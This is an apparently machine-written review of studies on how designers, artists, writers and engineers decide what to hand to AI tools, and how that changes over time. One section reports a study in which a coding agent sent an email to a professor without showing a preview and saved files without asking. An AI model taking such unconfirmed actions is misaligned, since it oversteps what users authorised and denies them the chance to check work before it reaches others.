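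| Drawing the logo | More directions to show, sooner | The client's wish for human work, and copyright |
| Writing the presentation | A quick first draft | The designer answers for any mistakes |
| Exporting production files | Less routine work | Very little |

The client's rules forbid delegating the summaries, which designers in the surveys readily hand over, but let the agency automate the exports. The rules also keep the drawing with designers, many of whom want to do it anyway. A designer who wants to keep the sketching can cite the client's wishes and copyright, which may persuade a manager more than her enjoyment of it. She would lose these arguments if the client wanted only a low price.

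Rules that ignore deadlines may lead designers to hide their use of AI rather than reduce it. In Cha and colleagues' study, companies' approval processes could take longer than a project, and staff used tools unofficially. A designer in that position may generate a logo, tidy it up and not mention the AI, so the agency gets the work quickly and the client believes it has bought human work.

The client, a café chain, may not find out whether copyright protects its logo until a competitor copies it. In a Munich case, the man who claimed copyright had to prove that he had made the creative choices. The café chain would need similar proof that its designer had made them. Sketches would be the best evidence, but the designer skipped them to meet the deadline.

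## Do creators hand over more than they say or intend?

Some creators hand over more than they say, but nobody knows how many, because few studies record both creators' stated limits and how they actually work. Creators can go past their limits without lying about it, since they may forget that an idea came from a chatbot or give an instruction that covers more than they meant.

### The comic authors and their plans

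In the comic study by Kim and colleagues, the 16 participants said after each step how they would use AI for that step in future, so their use can be compared with their plans. All had published at least one comic online and had tried generative AI before. Twelve had been making digital comics for one to three years, and only one for more than ten.

Participants had to set the story in a school. They had ten minutes for the story, ten for the main character's design and 15 for the drawing, but they could finish early or ask for more time. The researchers gave a short tutorial before each step, supplied pens and paper, and saved every prompt.

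In more than half of the 48 cases (16 authors at three steps), the author delegated at one of the two highest of five levels, accepting the AI's work whole or changing it slightly. Judging from the paper's averages, nine authors did so for the story, nine for the character design and eight for the drawing.

Heavy delegation didn't always mean less work. In the drawing step, authors at the two highest levels of delegation sent Midjourney the most requests, about 10.9 each, counting clicks on buttons such as the one that widens the canvas. Authors at the middle level sent 8, and those at the lowest levels sent 6.3. The heavy delegators also took slightly longer, at 669 seconds against 633. An author who accepted a picture almost untouched may have gone through many pictures to get it. In the story step, heavy delegators sent fewer requests and finished a little sooner.

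When the authors described their plans, they changed their level in 28 of the 48 cases, and 23 of those changes were to a lower level. In nine cases, the author dropped from one of the two highest levels to one of the two lowest, most often from accepting everything to using AI only to evaluate their own idea.

Thirteen authors complained about the effort of rewriting prompts, ten felt they had lost control over the work, and ten found the results unoriginal. Authors could give more than one reason. One who felt pushed straight to a result asked, "Do I even need to do anything?" Another preferred drawing by hand to typing more and more detail. Two worried that other users would get the same output.

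The study's design doesn't fully support reading this as a record of people going too far and regretting it. The researchers had asked the authors to use AI at every step, so the authors had not freely chosen their starting levels. Someone who normally draws her characters by hand may have been planning to return to that, and an author who had started at "full" could only move down.

An instruction to use AI doesn't determine how much people use it, though. *Delegating or Doing?* studied students using a web application with an AI assistant. One group was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible, but some of them hardly touched it. Those students could easily do the tasks by clicking around the application, whereas the comic authors had just had a lesson in prompting. The instruction probably raised the comic authors' levels of AI use, but it can't account for all the differences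 between them.

Another weakness is that the authors used ChatGPT 3.5 and a version of Midjourney from about 2023, which may explain many of the complaints about prompting and dull results. Better tools are less likely to fix the loss of agency, because if the AI wrote a better story, the author would have even less to do. Some comparisons also rest on very few people. Only one author worked at the lower levels in the story step, so the average time and number of prompts for that group come from one person.

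The largest problem is that the study compares what authors had just done with what they said they would do. Authors could plan to delegate less than they just had because the session taught them to, or because people generally claim to delegate less than they do. In the second case, they might have kept delegating as much as before. A second session some weeks later, with AI available but optional, would help tell these explanations apart.

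### Wanting control in interviews

Creative professionals sometimes describe a gap between what they hand over and what they say or intend. Anthropic (2025) had its chatbot Claude interview 125 of them for 10 to 15 minutes each. Almost half were writers and about a fifth were visual artists, with smaller numbers of designers, filmmakers, musicians and craft workers.

All 125 people in Anthropic's interviews said they wanted to remain in control of their creative output, but many also described moments when AI had driven the decisions. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician reluctantly admitted that a plugin had most of the control. Others kept to their limits, or believed they did. A gamebook writer had rarely felt that the AI was making the creative decisions and called the collaboration mostly an illusion. Anthropic doesn't give a number for "many", so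 the interviews show that there is a gap between the control people want and the control they keep, but not how common it is.

The artist's remark doesn't necessarily contradict a wish for control. An art director can control a campaign even when most of the ideas came from other people, provided she chooses among them and can reject them all. In the same way, an artist who takes 60 percent of her ideas from AI could still be in control. The musician's plugin is harder to reconcile with a wish for control, because the musician described it as controlling the work.

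Creators may also knowingly exceed their own limits because of AI's benefits. Of the 125, 97 percent said AI saved them time and 68 percent said it improved their work. A photographer who used it for routine editing had cut delivery time from 12 weeks to about three. One artist expected to have to keep using generative AI, and perhaps to sell generated work, just to make a living, and so would knowingly be handing over more than they wanted to.

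Interview answers also depend on who will hear them. Most of these professionals mentioned managing how others judged their AI use, and one map artist didn't want the business associated with AI and its stigma. The participants had agreed to let Anthropic publish their transcripts, which gave them a reason to understate their use. But they were recruited from online platforms for paid tasks and interviewed by an AI, so the sample may lean towards people who are comfortable with AI.

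### Why 65 percent and 47 percent can both be right

Anthropic also interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce, 14 percent of them in arts, design and media. Of the 1,000 people, 65 percent described AI's main role in their work as collaborative and 35 percent said that it mainly did tasks for them. Anthropic compared this with its analysis of conversations with Claude, in which 47 percent of tasks were collaborative, 49 percent were automated and the rest were unclassified.

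This could mean that people hand over more than they admit. Anthropic lists that possibility among five explanations:

- The people it interviewed may differ from the people whose conversations it analysed.
- People may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which makes a conversation look more automated than the work was.
- They may use other companies' AI for other tasks.
- Their descriptions of how they work with AI may not match what they do.
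- They may experience their use as more collaborative than the conversations suggest.

The two figures also measure different things, one being a share of people and the other a share of tasks. Suppose 100 people each do the same number of tasks. For 65 of them, 60 percent of tasks are collaborative, so they truthfully call AI's main role collaborative. For the other 35, only 25 percent are. The share of collaborative tasks is then 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.25, or about 48 percent. Everyone has described their use accurately, yet the gap between 65 and 48 percent is almost exactly the one Anthropic found.

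Reworking after the chat probably matters a lot in design. If the café's designer asks for a dozen palettes and closes the chat, the log shows an automated task. She may then spend an hour in Illustrator building her own scheme around one green, but the company that runs the chatbot can't see that work. The gap between 65 and 47 percent is therefore weak evidence that creative workers understate what they delegate.

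### Forgetting where an idea came from

Research on memory gives better grounds for doubting what people say about their AI use. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) gave 184 people eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For every problem, participants wrote five short ideas, then expanded each into a sentence. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in alternating order, so they wrote some sentences themselves from AI ideas and used AI to write others from their own ideas.

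About a week later, the participants saw their own sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never written. For each one they remembered, they said whether they had used AI to come up with the idea and whether they had used AI to write the sentence. The table shows how often they were right about the idea, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
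|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% |

People who had taken an idea from the chatbot and written it up themselves usually claimed the idea as their own. They did worse than if they had guessed at random between the two possible answers. They also overestimated their accuracy, on average by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences.

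The comic authors' middle level, where the author reworks an AI suggestion to fit an idea, is close to the case that people remembered worst. If the same happens in design, a designer who develops a chatbot's suggestion by hand may later sincerely describe the idea as her own. Surveys that ask about the most recent project, or about habits over a year, would then understate how many ideas came from AI. The Milan students' reports of how often they edit AI output also depend on memory.

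The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for professional work. Participants produced 40 ideas in one sitting, most of them about three words long, on subjects they hadn't chosen. A designer is more likely to remember how she arrived at a logo she defended to a client, though she may be less sure who suggested one of several color palettes.

People can also misjudge their part in a task they have just finished, at least when it lies outside their expertise. The evidence comes from data analysis rather than design, though five of the participants were designers. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at one technology company 30 minutes to build a model with an AI agent that predicts which employees will leave. The participants rated their own involvement on a five-point scale, and two researchers did the same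 from recordings and transcripts.

Twelve of the 20 designers had little experience of data analysis. On average, these novices rated their own involvement 1.08 points higher than the researchers did. Seven overstated it, and none understated it. The eight experts' ratings were within 0.12 points of the researchers'. Two novices handed in complete analyses but couldn't explain how the model worked, and hadn't noticed that the data didn't record who had left.

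If this pattern holds more widely, designers may describe their own craft fairly accurately but overestimate their part in jobs that are new to them. Many designers now do such jobs, since most of those in the investors' survey had taken on more product or engineering tasks. Ma and colleagues studied 20 people doing one task, so they treat their findings as hypotheses. The ratings are also inexact, because the two researchers who made them agreed well but not perfectly before settling their differences.

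### Sixteen designers on camera

Recording designers as they work avoids relying on their memory. In *When Designers Sweat*, Cavallin and Spagnol (2026) gave 16 professional designers an hour to invent a new immersion blender and produce three pictures of it: a general view, a technical detail and a hand using it. The designers worked on their own laptops with their preferred AI tools. The researchers recorded their screens, logged their keyboard and mouse input, filmed the hands of those who sketched, and had an observer take notes. Three professors with design experience later rated the concepts.

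The designers also filled in matching questionnaires before and after the task, covering AI's speed, its creative help, its use for refining ideas, its difficulties and their own experience with it. None of the five groups of answers changed significantly. Judging by the questionnaires alone, the hour seems to have gone roughly as the designers expected.

The recordings showed that some designers got stuck in loops, where they kept rewriting a request without getting the image they wanted. This happened only when they were generating images, never when they were using ChatGPT to think something through. Four designers had no loops and two had five or more. The average answer to the question about loops rose only from 2.69 to 3.00 out of 5 because it combined some designers' bad experiences with others' smooth ones.

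The recordings also showed that 14 of the 16 designers spent little or no time on final refinement. Most worked on the concept until the last minute. This casts some doubt on the claim, made by 81 percent in the investors' survey, that designers keep the final polish for themselves. A designer who runs out of time with a generated picture on the screen has let the AI supply the finish, even if she prefers to do that work herself. This was much more likely under the one-hour limit than on a project lasting weeks, so the study shows how deadlines could lead designers to hand over the final polish, but not how often they do.

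Before the task, nine of the 16 designers reported using AI to generate images, and 12 reported using it in the early phases of their projects. During the hour-long task, 11 generated images and 15 used AI for ideas or to check their thinking. These differences are small, and the designers knew that the researchers were studying AI, so the results are not enough to conclude that they do more with AI at work than they say.

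Designers' requests to AI are more revealing than their own accounts of what they delegate. One designer began by asking ChatGPT which elements of an immersion blender could be revised, which invites the AI to frame the problem. Another asked for five innovative concepts. Both requests cover sub-tasks that many designers say they keep for themselves, but they don't prove that the designers adopted the answers. A third designer told the interviewer that they used AI mainly to check whether an idea was physically feasible, and not much to find ideas.

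The interviews also turned up a kind of delegation that designers seldom mention in surveys, accepting the AI's advice without question. One designer relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice as a professional voice and said, "I don't question the information that actually arrives." The professors gave this designer's concept 4.7 out of 5, the second-highest score, but they were judging pictures and couldn't test whether the technical advice behind them was right.

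Handing over less seems to have left designers happier with the result. The five designers who used AI only to think and check had an average satisfaction of 3.2 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for the ten who also generated images. But the professors rated the concepts from those ten 1.1 points higher for aesthetic quality.

Designers who had at most one loop also received better ratings, averaging 4.0 or more, than those with four or more loops, who averaged 3.1. This doesn't show that loops make designs worse, because a poor tool could cause both the loops and the low ratings. The lowest-rated designer blamed a free image tool that couldn't keep the same blender from one picture to the next. The four designers without loops scored 3.2, 3.6, 4.1 and 5.0, so avoiding loops didn't guarantee a high rating.

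Cavallin and Spagnol chose designers who already used AI regularly and thought it relevant to design, and all of them knew someone was watching. Reluctant designers might behave quite differently. The researchers didn't ask the designers beforehand which sub-tasks they refuse to delegate, so we can't tell who broke their own rules. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes a method that could help. People would be free to do a component by hand, give it to the AI or take it back, and researchers would log each handover. They would ask for trust ratings only occasionally, to avoid interrupting the work, and could then see where people's behaviour doesn't match the trust they report.

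### When an agent takes the last step

AI agents can also go beyond what people want to delegate by doing a step they meant to keep for themselves. The 20 computer science students in *Assistant or Actor?* used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the agent competently did something that the student would not have authorised.

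In the clearest case, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, and 18 said they would have wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped in case there was something to add or leave out. That student had delegated more than they intended, even though the agent followed the instruction.

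In a planning task, the agent produced a useful schedule but also saved it as a file without asking, which surprised eight students. However, students were fairly relaxed when the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, although a mistake could have lost them marks. They could look at the file themselves before submitting it. This suggests that the students cared less about how much was at stake than about whether they could check the agent's work.

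Some of the regret may have been about what the email said rather than about permission to send it, since students rated the email the least successful of the five tasks, at 3.70 out of 5 against 4.30 or more for the others. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, with a version of OpenClaw that acts without showing its work first. An agent that showed a preview might have caused little regret. The email only went to a test account, though, and students would probably have minded more if a real professor had received it.

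People don't necessarily act on this caution when they hand out work. In *Delegating or Doing?*, the 50 students who had the assistant showed no significant difference in how much they used it to read, create, update or delete records, although the researchers had expected less use for riskier operations such as deletion. The students sent it an average of 0.386 messages per deletion task and 0.250 per update task. About half the variation in use came from differences between people. The records were invented, so students lost nothing by deleting them, and the same people might be more careful with their own files. The researchers still conclude that the tool should include safeguards such as previews and an undo function, because software designers can't count on users to delegate less when an operation is risky.

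### What carries over to creative tools

Neither of these studies involved design work, but their findings probably apply wherever an agent's action reaches other people or is hard to reverse. Many actions in a design program don't reach anyone else and are easy to undo. Others, such as an agent's edits to a shared canvas, are easy to undo but immediately visible to colleagues. Here is how four actions would look in the café job.

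| What the agent does | Can the designer undo it? | Who may see it before she checks it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a dozen palettes in a new file | Yes | Nobody |
| Changes the logo on a shared canvas | Yes | Colleagues working on the same canvas |
| Posts a draft in the owner's Slack channel | Partly, by deleting the message | The café's owner |
| Sends the cup artwork to the printer | Not once printing starts | The printer |

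The designer could reasonably let an agent do the first of these without asking. For the last two, approving a plan in advance wouldn't let her see the finished message before it went out, which is what the students wanted. A designer might approve the plan "export the logo and post it in Slack" but stop the post if she saw the logo. She needs a second check just before the work goes out.

Image generators create a less noticeable version of the same problem because they fill in whatever the request leaves open. If a designer asks only for a logo of an old oven, the AI determines the shape of the door, the angle and the number of bricks. She has delegated those choices by not mentioning them.

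Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, describe a Google DeepMind prototype that shows users such choices before it generates anything. After the user types a request, the prototype displays what the user mentioned and what the AI would add, and marks the two differently. It also asks questions about unclear points, each with three to five answers and a "You Decide" button that leaves that choice to the AI. Users can set how freely it adds things. In an example about a cat's party, the middle setting adds a party table and the highest adds a disco ball.

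Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried the prototype for 30 minutes. Five worked in AI research or engineering, and only two were practising designers. All eight rated the questions as giving them more agency than their usual AI tools did. One of the designers said the questions drew attention to things he or she hadn't thought through.

This is only an early sign that showing the choices helps, because there was no comparison group and the testers were colleagues. The participants also felt more in control, but did not feel that the work was more their own. On a scale where 3 meant no change, their average ratings were 4.09 for agency, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship (willingness to claim public credit). Opinions on ownership and authorship were sharply divided. One participant, who had picked from the AI's options at every step, felt no ownership of the final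 product and was no longer sure it was what they had originally wanted.

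## How does delegation change over years of use?

Most studies of creative delegation last an hour or less. The comic authors in *I am not thinking anymore, just following the path* revised their plans after a single session, but what they did the following year is unknown. To find out how delegation develops, researchers have to study the same people repeatedly, as one team did every year from 2021 to 2025 with a group of Chinese digital painters. These painters make two-dimensional pictures in programs such as Photoshop, often for games, online novels, comics and animation.

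The team has published two analyses of this group. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine the yearly interviews with a yearly questionnaire. In *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use only the interviews to examine which parts of the work the painters gave to AI and which they kept. Because both papers describe the same people, agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

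### Seventeen painters and five interviews

The researchers recruited 17 painters, ten women and seven men aged 19 to 34, through Chinese social media in 2021. Eleven worked professionally for game studios, publishers or design firms, and six painted as a hobby. All of them had at least a year's experience, had heard of generative AI and had agreed to take part for five years. The yearly interviews lasted about an hour each and followed the same guide, which included questions about the stages at which the painters had used AI and how they had worked its output into their pictures.

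Thirteen painters gave an interview every year. The 2026 paper reports 17, 15, 15, 14 and 14 interviews for the five years. The text of the 2025 paper gives lower numbers for the last three years (14, 13 and 13), but its table of the painters' jobs and its averages match the higher ones. For example, its average score of 7.57 for 2025 is possible with whole-number answers from 14 people (106 ÷ 14) but not from 13.

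The papers also quote some of the same painters' remarks in different words. A similar remark, that clients now expect AI in concept sketches, comes from painter P7 in the 2025 paper and painter P6 in the 2026 paper. According to the job table, P7 had no clients that year. The 2026 paper says that bilingual researchers checked its central quotations against the Mandarin, so its wording is probably more reliable. Even so, the quotations are better evidence of what a painter meant than of the exact words.

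### From a toy to an insult, 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the painters had little generative AI to delegate to, only apps that imitated a style or made an avatar, and filters in Photoshop. On a questionnaire scale from 0 to 10, they rated how often they used generative AI in their creative work at 0.06 on average, and only P1 reported any use. P3 tried it for fun and said "it felt like a toy". P5 spent an afternoon with a couple of apps and asked for a warrior, but the result had the wrong proportions.

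The painters' view of AI worsened in 2022, when text-to-image generators became widely available and their pictures filled the painters' forums. P1 thought the pictures were all alike and called them "shallow, soulless". P14 asked, "what does my signature mean anymore?" P2 said an AI that borrowed from her drawings without her permission was stealing her future work.

P5's complaint about AI changed in a way that matters for delegation. In 2021 she had said that AI didn't know what she wanted, which a better program could fix. By 2022 she objected that AI doesn't observe anything, and better pictures would not answer that objection. When she drew a forest, she drew a place where she had been, with its light and air, whereas AI worked out what a forest usually looks like. "That's not creation, that's retrieval," she said.

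The table shows the two questions for which the 2025 paper reports an average for every year, both on the 0-to-10 scale.

| Year | Painters | Positive attitude towards AI in creative work | Importance of clarifying copyright and authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | 2.18 | 7.82 |
| 2022 | 15 | 1.20 | 8.40 |
| 2023 | 15 | 5.07 | 9.07 |
| 2024 | 14 | 8.07 | 9.57 |
| 2025 | 14 | 7.57 | 9.57 |

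Painters liked AI less in 2022 than in 2021, but their average use rose from 0.06 to 1.33, so the attitude scores are a poor guide to what they delegated. Neither paper reports how many painters handed over each sub-task in each year, so the account of which sub-tasks they handed over, and when, depends on the interviews.

### Backgrounds, references and client drafts, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, several painters began using AI for reference images, colour schemes, backgrounds, rough sketches and drafts to show clients. They still chose among the results, corrected them, added their own style and took responsibility for the finished work.

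Designers often began by using AI images as references. In 2023, P6, who works on games for a large company, was saving AI-generated comic characters on her phone because she liked their colours and could consult them when she drew. By 2024, P2 was generating background images, which she found "extremely convenient". P15 gave the AI a general idea, had it make a rough sketch and used the sketch to talk to the client.

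P15 delegated sketches that he needed to show a client an idea he already had. A designer who draws in order to find an idea would lose something by delegating the drawing. A survey that lists "sketching" as one activity would count both uses together, so P15's case does not necessarily contradict the surveys in which designers keep sketching for themselves.

P10's change of mind had more to do with pressure at work than with the pictures. In 2022 he disliked AI, but his colleagues kept posting AI drafts in their group chat and he felt out of touch if he ignored them. Two years later he was working on games for a large company and said he had no choice: "What takes me ten days to draw, AI can finish in a minute." He still thought his own work looked better, but said this didn't matter. A questionnaire would record that he had accepted AI, but not that he felt he had no choice.

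The painters' language also became less dismissive. According to the 2025 paper, descriptions such as "ugly" and "trash" fell from 155 in the 2022 interviews to 34 in 2023 and had nearly disappeared by 2024. The 2026 paper uses such counts only as background, because the interviews varied in length and the painters' vocabulary changed. In the questionnaire, worry that AI would make artworks alike and weaken individual style fell from 7.40 in 2022 to 2.57 in 2024.

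Concern about copyright and authorship rose during the same years. In 2022 the painters mainly asked whether companies could train AI on their pictures without permission. Once some of them were using AI for paid work, they also asked who owned a picture made with AI's help and how to credit it. Painters who delegated a background could still claim the picture as their own.

### Where the painters stood in 2025

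The painters' accounts diverged in 2025. Of the 14 interviewed that year:

- Six found that AI's technical polish had made pictures monotonous.
- Five reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment.
- Four described their communities splitting into people who embraced AI and people who rejected it.
- Two said they would limit AI to early ideas so that their own work didn't come to look like AI's.

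These groups can overlap. The numbers count only the painters who raised each point, so the other nine may also have lost income without mentioning it.

P14, a hobbyist, had settled on a sequence of four steps:

1. She draws the sketch by hand and never skips this step.
2. AI fills in the base colours.
3. She corrects whatever looks wrong, and says there is always something.
4. She does the final pass and all the details herself.

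She gave AI the base colours because colouring was where she had always got stuck. She described the four-step sequence as "the only way I feel like the drawing is still mine". In the 2025 paper's version of the same account, she says that it protects the quality of the drawing and makes the work feel meaningful. She may have had all of these reasons. Three years earlier she had worried about what her signature meant, and the four steps address that worry. Nobody was paying her to work faster, so she could arrange the steps as she liked.

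P6 lets AI help with backgrounds, colour references and sometimes a rough layout, but never with the character's face, where she thinks the expression and personality are. If AI designed the face, she said, she would be "approving someone else's work instead of drawing". Her stated reason isn't that AI draws faces badly, so a better generator wouldn't remove it, although she might then give up more by drawing faces herself.

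P2's experience shows why a painter who delegates willingly may come to regret the effect on her pay and workload. She called AI theft in 2022 but was using it for backgrounds in 2024. By 2025 she could finish three or four concept drawings a day, when one a week had once counted as fast at her company. Her pay was about the same, and because she delivered quickly, clients felt free to ask for more options and more rounds of revision. At that rate she would finish 15 to 20 drawings in a five-day week, so if her weekly pay hadn't changed, she would be earning between a fifteenth and a twentieth as much per drawing as before. Her figures are rough, but even if she overstated the increase threefold, her pay per drawing would have fallen by at least 80 percent.

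P8 described the same problem from the employer's side. In 2022 he worked on games for a large company and thought AI couldn't handle the composition and mood his studio depended on. After leaving, he concluded that employers compare a month of his work with three minutes of AI's and cut salaries first. He had earned about 7,000 yuan and knew of people now being offered half that.

P4, a design student and hobbyist, never found a division of work that suited him. In 2022 he had called AI pictures "visual gibberish". In 2025 he went through his skills one by one and judged that AI could do composition and colour and that its lines were almost good enough. He was no longer sure about character design or visual storytelling. "I just don't know where I fit," he said. He had no clients, so his distress can't have come from falling pay. Unlike P6, he couldn't name something in every picture that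 belonged to him.

The questionnaire results for 2025 look calmer. The average attitude was 7.57, only half a point lower than the year before, and worries about competition and demand stayed near their 2024 level. On whether AI might reduce demand or affect artists' careers, professionals averaged about 2.5 out of 10 and hobbyists nearly 4. But this comparison includes only eight painters, five professionals and three hobbyists, who answered every year and never changed status. According to the job table, P7, P8 and P9 had all stopped working professionally by 2023, and only P9 later returned. The comparison therefore leaves out the painters most likely to have a reason to worry.

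### Which causes can the study tell apart?

What the painters delegated could have changed because of better tools, experience of where AI fails, habit, pressure at work, or changes in who took part. All five operated over the same years, and the study can separate the effects of only some of them.

People dropping out can't explain the rise in favourable attitudes. In 2024 the 14 remaining painters' scores added up to 113. Even if the three missing painters had all answered 0, the average for the original 17 would have been 6.65, compared with 2.18 in 2021. Following the same people is an advantage over the yearly surveys of designers, which question different people each time. Changes of job are harder to account for. The group had 11 professionals in 2021 and eight in 2025, and three of those eight (P2, P9 and P10) had changed fields since 2021. The group may also have been unusual from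 the start, since a painter who wanted nothing to do with AI would probably not have volunteered to discuss it for five years.

The hobbyists provide a rough test of whether workplace pressure improved attitudes towards AI, because they had access to the same tools in the same years but had no employers. By 2025, the three hobbyists in the comparison averaged about 6 for their attitude towards AI, and the five professionals averaged nearly 8. The whole group had averaged 1.20 in 2022, so the hobbyists' attitudes must have improved a great deal too. Workplace pressure may explain some of the gap between the groups, but it probably isn't the main reason attitudes improved.

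Pressure seems to matter more for what people hand over. P10 said he used AI because his colleagues did, and P6 had a client who treated AI as standard practice in the concept phase. Outside China, the survey *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) also describes using or refusing AI as a continuing negotiation with clients and employers. Some of its respondents never generate images but still have to work from AI images that clients send them. Yet 65 percent said the time they were given for a task hadn't changed, while 33 percent said it had become shorter. The speed-up P2 described isn't universal, and a one-time survey can't show whether it is spreading.

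Better tools clearly played a part. The painters said so, and P6 was "shocked" by how good the images had become in 2023. But the study can't measure the size of this effect because no group kept using the 2022 versions, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that they did not separate it from the other changes. Better tools can't be the whole explanation, though, because some painters set firmer limits in 2025, when the tools were at their best.

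The study can't separate the effect of better tools from that of experience either, because the tools improved each year as designers gained experience. P14 seems to have learned from use that she will have to correct the colours, but she may also have handed over colouring only when AI became good enough to be worth correcting. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the tool the same while people gained experience.

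Long, Gero and Chilton (2024), in *Not Just Novelty*, came close to doing this over three weeks. They gave 12 experts in science and technology a tool for writing the opening of a Twitter thread that explains a technical subject to the public. The tool divides the job into seven steps. It suggests everyday examples of the subject, then common experiences and situations, then a personal anecdote, and finally some sample openings. At each step the writer can accept, change or regenerate the suggestion. Each expert wrote ten openings over ten sessions.

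The experts needed an average of 4.27 sessions to become familiar with the tool. After that they rated it 12.1 percent more useful than before, so its appeal wasn't only novelty. Most of the gain came from a feature that let them see and edit the instructions the tool sent to the language model, while ratings of the other features didn't change. They edited these instructions to keep the text relevant, steer the story and style, and save time. Their feeling of ownership also rose, and was stronger the more they involved themselves in the writing.

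This suggests that experience can teach people to steer AI more closely as well as to trust it more. P14's four steps are similar, because she has built her own checks around the step she gives away. But Long and colleagues studied 12 scientists who found this kind of writing difficult, and the experts had to use the tool in every session. The study shows how people's use matures once they have delegated a task, but not whether they would have kept delegating if they had been free to stop.

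The painter study offers the least evidence about habit. Someone who delegates from habit would continue after the original reason had gone, so testing for habit requires removing either the reason or the tool. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which people completed two kinds of creative task a day, either alone or with ChatGPT, and then lost access to it. They produced 3,302 ideas and 427 solutions across 16 tasks. The creative advantage disappeared when ChatGPT was removed, but the ideas remained similar to one another. AI can therefore affect people's work after they stop using it. However, the experiment did not measure whether people would have chosen to delegate again. Habit is also only one possible explanation for the link that Wheeler and colleagues found between prior use and wanting more automation.

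### How few studies return to the same people

The painter study appears to be the only one to follow working artists for years. Long and colleagues note that most studies of step-by-step AI tools like theirs last 30 to 60 minutes, and their own three-week study is long for the field.

*Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design* (2025) involved 13 musicians, including composers, producers and teachers, in designing a tool that makes variations on a piece of music. They took part in two workshops and tried the tool in their own practice for two weeks. Two weeks is long enough to find out whether a tool suits the way a composer works, but too short to show how its use changes when the composer loses a client, changes jobs or grows tired of the sound.

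Students have been easier to follow over longer periods. *Designing for Learning with Generative AI is a Wicked Problem* (2025) covers one semester of an introductory creative media course at an American university in autumn 2024. The students alternated each week between doing a task with conventional tools and repeating it with generative AI, which gave them a better basis for deciding what to delegate than most professionals get. Fourteen of the 54 students completed four interviews, about a month apart. The paper analyses the first and last interviews of two of them, Pat and Jay, whom the researchers chose because their accounts were the most detailed and thought-provoking. Their interviews can illustrate how opinions change, but two students chosen this way can't show what is typical.

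*Authorship Drift* (2026) measured change within a single session. As 302 people wrote with the help of a language model, their trust in it generally rose while their confidence in their own ability tended to fall. Those whose confidence kept falling were more likely to edit passively and felt less like the author. If that continued for months, a writer might delegate more and more because she thought less of her own work, which is close to how P4 sounded in 2025. The paper calls for longer studies to find out whether this happens.

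### A comparison from software

Researchers have better repeated measurements of software engineers, who can be compared with designers but can't stand in for them. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Of the 158 eligible people who answered the first survey, 95 also answered the second. The engineers rated whether they spent less or more time on six tasks when they used an AI assistant, from 1 (much less) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more). The table shows the 88 who rated every task both times.

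| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring (reorganising existing code) | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Average for creating | 2.51 | 2.40 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Average for checking | 2.77 | 2.92 |

None of the six tasks changed significantly, and neither did the average for creating or for checking, but the difference between the two averages did, growing from 0.26 to 0.53 (p = 0.006). The engineers' work had shifted from creating towards checking because they were saving more time on creating. They were still spending slightly less time on checking than they would have without AI, since the checking average was slightly below 3 in April.

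The questionnaire may also miss some of the checking. Several engineers described directing the assistant, judging its suggestions and deciding what to keep, which Vella and Blincoe call supervisory engineering work. The engineers may not have thought of this as reviewing or testing. The café's designer might similarly struggle to say how long she spends on colour, because looking through a dozen generated palettes is neither mixing colours nor quite choosing them.

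How often the engineers used AI barely changed. In the full samples, 57 percent used it daily in October and 61 percent in April. But 82 percent of those who answered twice had changed their combination of tools, and the average number of tools rose from 1.9 to 2.9. Because the engineers changed tools, this study, like the painter study, can't separate the effects of experience from those of better tools.

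There are some signs of learning, however. The share of engineers who worried most about whether AI's code would be easy to maintain rose from 3 to 19 percent, while the share who worried most about its quality fell from 44 to 36 percent. People tend to discover that code that works is hard to change only after they have used it for a while. With experience, one engineer had become much less cautious and checked fewer facts than six months earlier, while another now spent more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and maintainable.

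Work also became less pleasant for the engineers, as it did for some painters. Both times they were asked, 84 percent said AI had made them more productive, but the share who said it had worsened at least one of three aspects of their work (mental effort, concentration or the speed of feedback) rose from 14 to 27 percent. Concentration was the most common complaint. P2's output had also multiplied and she was no happier, though her complaint was about money.

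*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how people learn what to delegate. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of work with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August. Many staff began with simple questions and gradually handed over harder work. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps at first only for unknown routes, then for routes that were familiar except for the last mile, and finally for the daily commute, trusting it even when it suggested a different way.

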